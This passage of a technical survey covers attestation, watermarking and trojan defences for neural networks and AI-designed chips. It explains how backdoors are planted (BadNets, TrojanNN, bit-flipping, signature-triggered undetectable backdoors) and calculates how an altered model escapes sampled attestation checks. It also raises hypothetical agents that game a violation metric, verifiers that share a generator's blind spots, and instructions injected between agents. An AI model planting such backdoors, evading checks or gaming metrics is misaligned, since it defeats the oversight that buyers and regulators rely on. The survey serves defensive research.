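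A device maker might want this because it has tuned a model for its hardware and doesn't want a reseller to swap in another. DeepAttest was too limited for the language models that now run on phones. It was built for Intel's SGX technology, whereas most phones use Arm processors, and it handled networks with millions of parameters, not billions. An Arm TEE typically has 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory, but an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 8 gigabytes even at one byte per weight.

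*AttestLLM* (2025), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues including Koushanfar, avoids this problem by marking every layer separately, so that the TEE can check a few layers at a time. The method first measures how large the activations in each layer get. Layers with large peaks matter more to the model's answers, so they receive fewer bits. If two layers have peaks of 10 and 30 and share 40 bits, the first gets 30 and the second gets 10.

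Next, Zhang and colleagues run 64 secret texts through the model and record the activations that enter each layer. They adjust the layer's weights until its output, multiplied by a secret matrix, gives the chosen bits. A penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones. On-device models store weights as 4-bit or 8-bit numbers to save space, and this rounding damages some of the marks. The team then repairs the damaged marks by trying small random changes to the weights and moving in the direction that reduces the error.

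The device stores the recorded activations and the secret matrices in encrypted form. Checking takes little computation because the TEE can feed the stored input straight into layer 20 without running the first 19 layers.

On the device, a check works as follows:

1. After every 100 tokens that the model generates, a timer inside the TEE calls for a check.
2. The TEE picks a few layers at random, and the system copies them into its memory.
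3. The TEE decrypts the stored inputs, runs each layer and reads its bits.
4. If every bit matches, the model carries on. A single wrong bit triggers a reset of the device.

Meanwhile the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, monitors the memory that holds the model. Otherwise someone could give the TEE the approved model but run a different one.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models with between 1 and 15 billion parameters. Every layer of the marked models passed, and no layer of the unmarked ones did. Accuracy on standard tests fell by 0.15% or less on average. The checks made generation about 9% slower and increased its energy use by about 7%.

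AttestLLM reports 62 times lower latency overhead and 30 times lower energy overhead than the best earlier work, which ran the whole model inside the TEE piece by piece and made generation five to seven times slower. But the paper's averages imply that energy overhead is about 12 times lower for 4-bit models and 35 times lower for 8-bit ones. The paper does not compare AttestLLM with DeepAttest because the two need different hardware.

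### The odds of escaping

Random sampling means that an altered layer can escape a check. If a model has $L$ layers, an attacker has altered $t$ of them, and each check samples $k$, the chance of escaping $r$ checks is

$$P = \left(\frac{\binom{L-t}{k}}{\binom{L}{k}}\right)^{r}$$

The fraction is the number of samples that avoid every altered layer divided by the number of possible samples. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and AttestLLM samples 4 per check. Ten checks cover 1,000 tokens, a fairly short conversation.

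If 4 layers are altered, 20,475 of the 35,960 possible samples miss all of them, so the chance of escaping one check is 57%. Over ten checks it falls to about 0.4%. If only 1 layer is altered, the chance is 28/32 = 87.5% per check and about 26% over ten. The device would need 35 checks, or 3,500 tokens, to bring that below 1%. Someone who replaces the whole model fails the first check.

AttestLLM therefore works best against resellers who want to run an entirely different model, the threat it was designed for. It is slower to catch a small change in one layer, even though such a change might be enough to alter how the model behaves.

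### What the device maker has to trust

These odds also depend on who controls the device. The adversary is a reseller who holds it, yet Zhang and colleagues assume that the reseller cannot tamper with the TEE and that the operating system is trustworthy. They have some grounds for this, because the hardware verifies the system software at start-up. But in 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could break the protection of widely used TEEs. They studied server processors, not the Arm chip used to test AttestLLM, but their findings suggest that physical possession is a serious advantage. The operating system matters just as much, because the hypervisor relies on it to identify the model's memory.

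Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that replace some or all of the network's layers. They explain why the design should also resist forged marks and attacks on the TEE system, but they report no attempts to break it in those ways.

A second limit is that, even with perfect hardware, attestation shows only which model is running, not whether it behaves well. A model that gives dangerous advice will pass every check if the vendor has marked it.

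In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) try to attest a model's properties as well as its identity. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company's model achieved a given score on a safety test. The company runs the test inside a TEE that covers the processor and the graphics chip. The system computes hashes (short digital summaries) of the model, the test data, the procedure and the result, and the hardware signs them. The regulator can then check, without seeing the model, that it got this score on this test.

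Training data was difficult to handle because it is too big for protected memory and software reads it from an ordinary disk in random order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a hash that gives the same result regardless of the order in which the data is read. On commercial Intel and NVIDIA hardware, the overhead was below 11% for common operations. They exclude physical attacks, as most such work does. The regulator learns only what the test measured, so a model with a valid certificate can still misbehave in situations that the test left out.

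### Proving a mark without showing it

Watermarks have another weakness. To convince an arbitrator in a dispute, the owner normally has to reveal the signature, and anyone who learns it can try to forge or erase it. The owner of a picture can just add a new mark, but computer code has fewer places to hide one because most changes would stop the program from working.

Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Zero Knowledge Verifiable Watermarking of Code LLMs with ML/Crypto Co-Design*, present RoSeMary, a system that marks code written by a language model. A neural network makes harmless edits to each function, such as renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another, and the pattern of edits encodes 4 bits. A second network reads the bits back. Given one marked and one unmarked piece of code, the system gave the marked one the higher score about 97% of the time. Between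 95% and 98% of the working Python programs still passed their tests after marking.

Four bits is very little evidence, because unmarked code will match all of them by chance one time in 16, close to the 5% to 6% false-alarm rate the group measured on Python. A file with five functions has 20 bits, and unmarked code would match 19 or more of them only about once in 50,000 times.

The owner then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. She proves that she knows a signature that agrees closely enough with what the decoder reads from the disputed code. As with garbled circuits, she has to express the computation as a circuit, so the group replaced the decoder's nonlinear step with $x^2 + x$, which needs only multiplication and addition. This made no real difference to checking time by itself, but it let them combine two proofs into one, which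 cut the time from 235 milliseconds to 119. The owner makes the proof only once, in about 7 seconds, and it is 17 kilobytes.

The guarantee assumes that someone honest built the right decoder into the circuit and that the arbitrator follows the rules. The statement being proved also seems to have a gap. The published definition requires the owner to know a signature close to the decoder's output, but does not require her to have chosen it beforehand. She could run the decoder on a stranger's code, adopt the output as her signature and apparently get a valid proof. Requiring owners to register an encrypted record of their signature before any dispute would close the gap.

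The proof also can't help if the mark is gone. RoSeMary's detection score, where 0.5 is guessing, stayed above 0.93 after Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues renamed half the variables. When another language model rewrote the code, the score fell to 0.73 for Python and 0.64 for Java. *VOW* (2026) describes a system for privately checking ordinary text for a watermark, and it detected fewer than one in ten marked texts after paraphrasing.

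## Trojans in neural networks and in AI-designed chips (from 2018)

A network can pass every attestation check and still contain a neural trojan, or backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern triggers. A dishonest trainer could teach a network for driverless cars to misread any stop sign with a sticky note on it. The network would read other signs correctly, so the carmaker would have no reason to suspect it.

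Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published an attack of this kind, BadNets, in 2017. The attacker stamps a pattern, such as a small white square, onto some of the training pictures and relabels them with a chosen answer. The network learns to give that answer when the pattern appears. TrojanNN, from the same year, doesn't require the training data. The attacker picks a few neurons in a finished network, computes a pattern that activates them strongly, and adjusts the weights so that those neurons lead to the chosen answer.

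### Compared with a trojan in a chip

| | Hardware trojan | Neural trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rare combination of signals on the wires | A pattern in the input, such as a white square |
| Payload | Extra gates that, for example, let an intruder log in | The attacker's chosen answer |
| Untrusted supplier | A foundry or a vendor of circuit blocks | A company that trains networks or a site that shares them |
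| Under test | Passes tests for manufacturing faults | Is about as accurate as a clean network on ordinary inputs |

Koushanfar's group has worked on trojans in both neural networks and chips. *Towards Holistic Secure and Trustworthy Deep Learning* (Chen, 2022), a doctoral thesis whose committee Koushanfar chaired, covers detectors for each. It also includes ProFlip, an attack that plants a trojan by flipping a few bits of a network's weights in memory. Repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can disturb the bits in neighbouring rows, so a network may acquire a trojan after delivery, which is a good reason to protect the model and the hardware together.

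Trojans in neural networks differ from those in chips because a buyer can retrain a network but can't rearrange the gates in a finished chip. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried to repair networks by removing neurons that are barely active on clean inputs and then training a little further. But when another group applied the pruning to a road-sign network, the network's accuracy dropped rapidly.

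The other difference favours the attacker. A chip's designer has the netlist and knows which gates should be there, but nobody can specify a network's correct weights in advance. Buyers also have no clean copy for comparison, since they wouldn't need the suspect network if they had one.

### DeepFense

Koushanfar's group first built defences against a related threat, adversarial examples. These are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network without a Trojan give a wrong answer. The attacker has to compute the changes for each picture, whereas a single Trojan trigger works on almost any picture.

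*DeepFense* (Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, 2017) runs separate detectors alongside the network. Some are copies of the network, retrained to tighten the clusters of activations, as in DeepSigns. They treat an input as suspicious if it lands far from the centre of its cluster. Another detector compares patches of the image with typical patches for the class the network predicted.

Each copy needs about as much computation as the original, so a design tool calculates how many detectors fit the buyer's time limit and hardware. At 1,400 pictures a second, an FPGA ran eight detectors in parallel, while an Arm processor ran one. Using eight detectors instead of one raised the detection score from 0.76 to 0.96, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

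False alarms were the main weakness. Sixteen detectors stopped 84% of attacks on a digit-reading network by an attacker who knew about them, but they also rejected 27.6% of legitimate inputs. A more lenient setting reduced these figures to 66% and 8.4%, but neither setting would be acceptable in a car.

### How DeepInspect finds a trigger

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) checks a network for trojans before anyone uses it. Making a clean network assign arbitrary pictures to a given class takes a fairly large change to the pictures. With a trojan, a small pattern is enough to make the network choose the attacker's class, so an abnormally small change reveals the trojan.

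The method has three steps:

1. **Reconstruct likely training data.** The buyer rarely has the original pictures. The software adjusts an image to minimise $1 - f(x;t)$, where $f(x;t)$ is the network's confidence that image $x$ belongs to class $t$. It repeats this for every class.
2. **Train a generator of triggers.** This is a second network, which takes random noise $z$ and a class $t$ and produces a change $G(z,t)$. Training penalises changes that fail to move a picture into class $t$, that make it look artificial or that are too large. The final triggers must work at least 95% of the time.
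3. **Look for an outlier.** The software measures the change for each class and flags any that is much smaller than the rest.

Suppose nine classes need changes of size 34, 46, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53 and 55. The median is 50. The four values below it differ from it by 16, 4, 2 and 1, and the median of those differences is 3. Multiplying 3 by 1.4826 gives 4.45, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The smallest value has a score of 16/4.45 = 3.6, above the cutoff of 2, and the next smallest has a score of 0.9.

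Chen and colleagues tested five trojaned networks, which recognised digits, road signs, everyday objects or faces. They flagged all five, with scores from 3.15 to 6.91, and none of the clean versions. They describe the cutoff as a 5% significance level, but that applies to a single class. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, a clean network with 1,000 classes would have about 23 classes below the cutoff. The absence of false alarms suggests that the sizes were less spread out than a normal distribution would predict, which may not be true of other networks.

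The generator can also help repair a network. Chen and colleagues stamped its triggers onto reconstructed pictures, labelled them correctly and trained the network further. This cut the original triggers' success rate from at least 97% to between 7% and 10%. With real clean data instead, the rate fell to about 3%. Accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point in some networks and rose slightly in others.

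The method missed a trojan that targeted seven of the ten digit classes, presumably because small changes were no longer unusual. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method could choose target classes for which the change doesn't stand out, though the trojan might then work less often.

### Who inverted the first trigger

On her UC San Diego biography page, Koushanfar claims credit for "the first trigger inversion methodology" for detecting poisoning attacks. Trigger inversion means working backwards from a network to the trigger, as DeepInspect does. But *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presented such a method in May 2019, three months before DeepInspect appeared at a conference.

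Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. For each class $t$, it minimises

$$\ell\big(t,\ f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean pictures $x$. The first term is large when the altered picture isn't classified as $t$, and the second is large when the mask covers a lot of the picture. Wang and colleagues then look for a class with an unusually small mask, using nearly the same outlier test and the same cutoff of 2.

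The DeepInspect paper credits Neural Cleanse with taking "the first step" and calls it the only existing work on the problem. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that DeepInspect needs no clean data and handles all the classes together. DeepInspect was 5.3 to 9.7 times faster than Neural Cleanse on networks with at least 1,000 classes, though slower on small ones. It also found triggers of sizes that Neural Cleanse missed when Chen and colleagues ran both methods on reconstructed pictures, but the two performed about equally well with clean data.

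The claim that DeepInspect was the first black-box method, needing no access to the network's internals, is less certain. Training a generator normally means passing error signals back through the inspected network, which is difficult if the buyer can only send queries. In 2022, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, including Koushanfar, made a similar claim for a later method in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*. That paper also covers triggers that alter the whole picture with a filter.

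Trigger inversion has done less well in tests by outsiders. Wang and colleagues had used Neural Cleanse to detect all six of their trojaned networks. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, tried it on a large set of trojaned digit networks with varied triggers and training settings, and it detected about 18%. They didn't test DeepInspect, but it relies on the same assumption about small triggers.

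### Removing triggers on the device

*CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) checks each picture as it arrives and tries to recover the right answer. The buyer needs a few hundred or a few thousand clean, unlabelled pictures and doesn't have to retrain the network.

The software cuts a picture into small patches, describes each by its fine and coarse detail, and tries to rebuild it from a few patterns in a stored dictionary. For road signs, it uses five patterns out of 1,000. The dictionary comes from clean pictures, so the software usually rebuilds a trigger badly. It blanks out the badly rebuilt areas before passing the picture to the network.

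A trigger such as a sticky note may look ordinary enough to pass the patch check. CLEANN therefore also rebuilds the activations near the end of the network from a second dictionary and passes the rebuilt version on, which can remove the trigger's effect.

Javaheripi and colleagues set the alarm threshold with a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often values can fall far from their average, whatever their distribution. If the chance of a false alarm on one patch is at most $p$, they calculate that the chance for an image of $n$ patches is at most $1-(1-p)^n$. A 32×32-pixel image of a road sign has 64 patches, so $p$ must be about one in 6,400 to keep false alarms below 1% of clean signs.

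| Task and trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Correct answer recovered | Accuracy lost on clean pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, square | 100% | 0% | 98.7% | 0.1 |
| Road signs, square | 99.4% | 0% | 94.7% | 0 |
| Road signs, Firefox logo | 99.8% | 1.7% | 83.5% | 0.4 |
| Faces, square | 93.5% | 0% | 70.1% | 0.8 |
| Faces, watermark | 58.6% | 0% | 41.4% | 2.0 |

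The 70.1% for faces is close to the network's 74.9% accuracy on clean faces. The watermark also covered much of the face, so there was less left to recognise. Both types of attack were older than CLEANN, and an attacker who knew about the dictionary might build a trigger from ordinary-looking patches.

The hardware made the defence faster. In software, the defence processed 11 pictures a second on an embedded processor and 28 on a server graphics card. It spent most of its time choosing dictionary patterns one after another, which graphics cards do poorly because they are built for parallel work. The group's FPGA circuit for this step was up to 10 times faster than processors and 18 times faster than graphics cards.

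In 2023, Zhang, Hussain and colleagues in Koushanfar's group reviewed defences against adversarial examples, poisoned models and deliberately induced hardware faults. Their paper, *Systemization of Knowledge*, concluded that co-designed defences outperform software-only ones. They had developed several co-designed defences themselves. DeepFense and CLEANN support the conclusion on speed and energy use. Faster hardware can also improve detection indirectly, by allowing more detectors to run, but it can't expose a trojan that leaves no statistical trace.

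### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that such trojans can exist if standard cryptography is secure. Their proof is the most serious objection to inspecting finished models for trojans.

One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model so that it changes its answer whenever part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. DeepInspect's generator, or a tester who can only send inputs, would have to forge a signature to find a trigger. Koushanfar relied on a similar ability to hide a secret input in her 2012 proofs for chip locks, but here it helps the attacker.

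Someone who can inspect the model might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore constructed another backdoor, for certain training methods based on random features, that is undetectable even to someone with all the weights and training data. The attacker follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

A certificate that a company ran a given algorithm on given data would be accurate even for the backdoored model, so attestation would also have to show where the random numbers came from. But the stronger proof covers only specific training methods, so it doesn't establish that every deep network can hide a backdoor from someone who reads its weights.

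It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it, an approach Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan took with Shafer and Vafa in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). For example, if the right answer $f(x)$ is a weighted sum of the inputs, then $f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$ for any $r$. A user who suspects that $x$ contains a trigger can pick $r$ at random, ask the model about $x+r$ and $r$, and subtract. Neither query is likely to contain the trigger, so the result is right if the model is accurate on ordinary inputs. However, tasks like recognising a face are far from a weighted sum, and removing backdoors from large networks with a similar guarantee is much harder.

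Attackers who poison data may also have less power than the proof assumes, a limit stated in the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). Someone who plants documents in a language model's training data does not control the training program or its random numbers. If the limit holds for language models, detection is still worth pursuing against this kind of attack.

### When AI agents design the chip

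Koushanfar connected the two kinds of trojan in *Agentic Design Automation for Embedded Systems*, a 2026 keynote at Embedded Systems Week, a conference on computers built into other devices. AI agents, programs that plan steps and use software tools, are beginning to take over chip design, from the initial architecture to the final approval before manufacture. An attacker could poison a model that writes circuit descriptions, giving it a neural trojan whose payload is a hardware trojan added to certain designs. The hardware trojan would reach the foundry as part of the official design, so chip testers would no longer have the clean netlist they have always relied on.

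Her abstract lists other risks. Malicious instructions can spread through the messages that agents exchange or the descriptions of the tools they use. Agents can expose one company's design to another when they share information. Agents that keep learning have no fixed version to certify. Without verified identities, limited permissions and records of each agent's actions, a bad change would be difficult to trace.

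Koushanfar also warns that agents that generate and verify designs may come from the same model and approve their own mistakes. Suppose a generator makes 100 errors. A verifier that independently misses 10% of them leaves 10. If the verifier shares the generator's blind spots for half of the errors, it misses those 50 and 10% of the other 50, which leaves 55. Koushanfar's abstract gives no measured rate, and the size of the problem depends on how much the errors overlap. A verifier from a different developer would help only if it had different blind spots.

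Agents may also optimize something that is easy to check instead of what the designer wanted. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the two can differ. The researchers' automated workflow examined a control block in NVIDIA's open-source accelerator for neural networks. It simulated 31 requests from an unprivileged source and recorded 30 security violations, because the block forwarded 30 of the requests to other parts of the chip without checking permissions. The researchers point out that the chip may still be safe if something else filters requests before they reach this block. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of violations could add a needless check here and overlook a real gap elsewhere.

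Koushanfar describes the resulting defects as "fabricated, replicated, and unpatchable". "Unpatchable" is a little too strong, since owners can reconfigure an FPGA and software can sometimes avoid a faulty part of an ordinary chip. But correcting an ordinary chip's circuit means making new chips, and Hasan and colleagues note that security fixes cost far more when they are made late.

Her proposed defences draw on her earlier work. One is to check AI-generated designs against physics, presumably through simulation and measurement, rather than rely on another model's assessment. Hasan and colleagues likewise want simulation and formal reasoning to back up the AI's output. This would catch many shared errors, but simulation can easily miss a trojan because it covers only the inputs someone tries.

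She also proposes using attestation and provenance to record which agent and model version made each change. That would help investigators after a failure, though an approved agent can still make a bad change. Cryptographic computing could keep designs confidential between companies, but its overhead is still too high for agents that run on large language models.

The abstract ends with the question, "How do we establish verifiable trust in the agents that monitor other agents?" Adding an agent to watch the monitor raises the same question about the new agent. The chain has to end in something that isn't an agent, such as a circuit simulator or a program that checks formal proofs. A proof can cover every possible input, including a trojan's trigger. But somebody has to state the property to prove, and if an agent chooses the wrong one, the chip may be unsafe even if the proof is valid.
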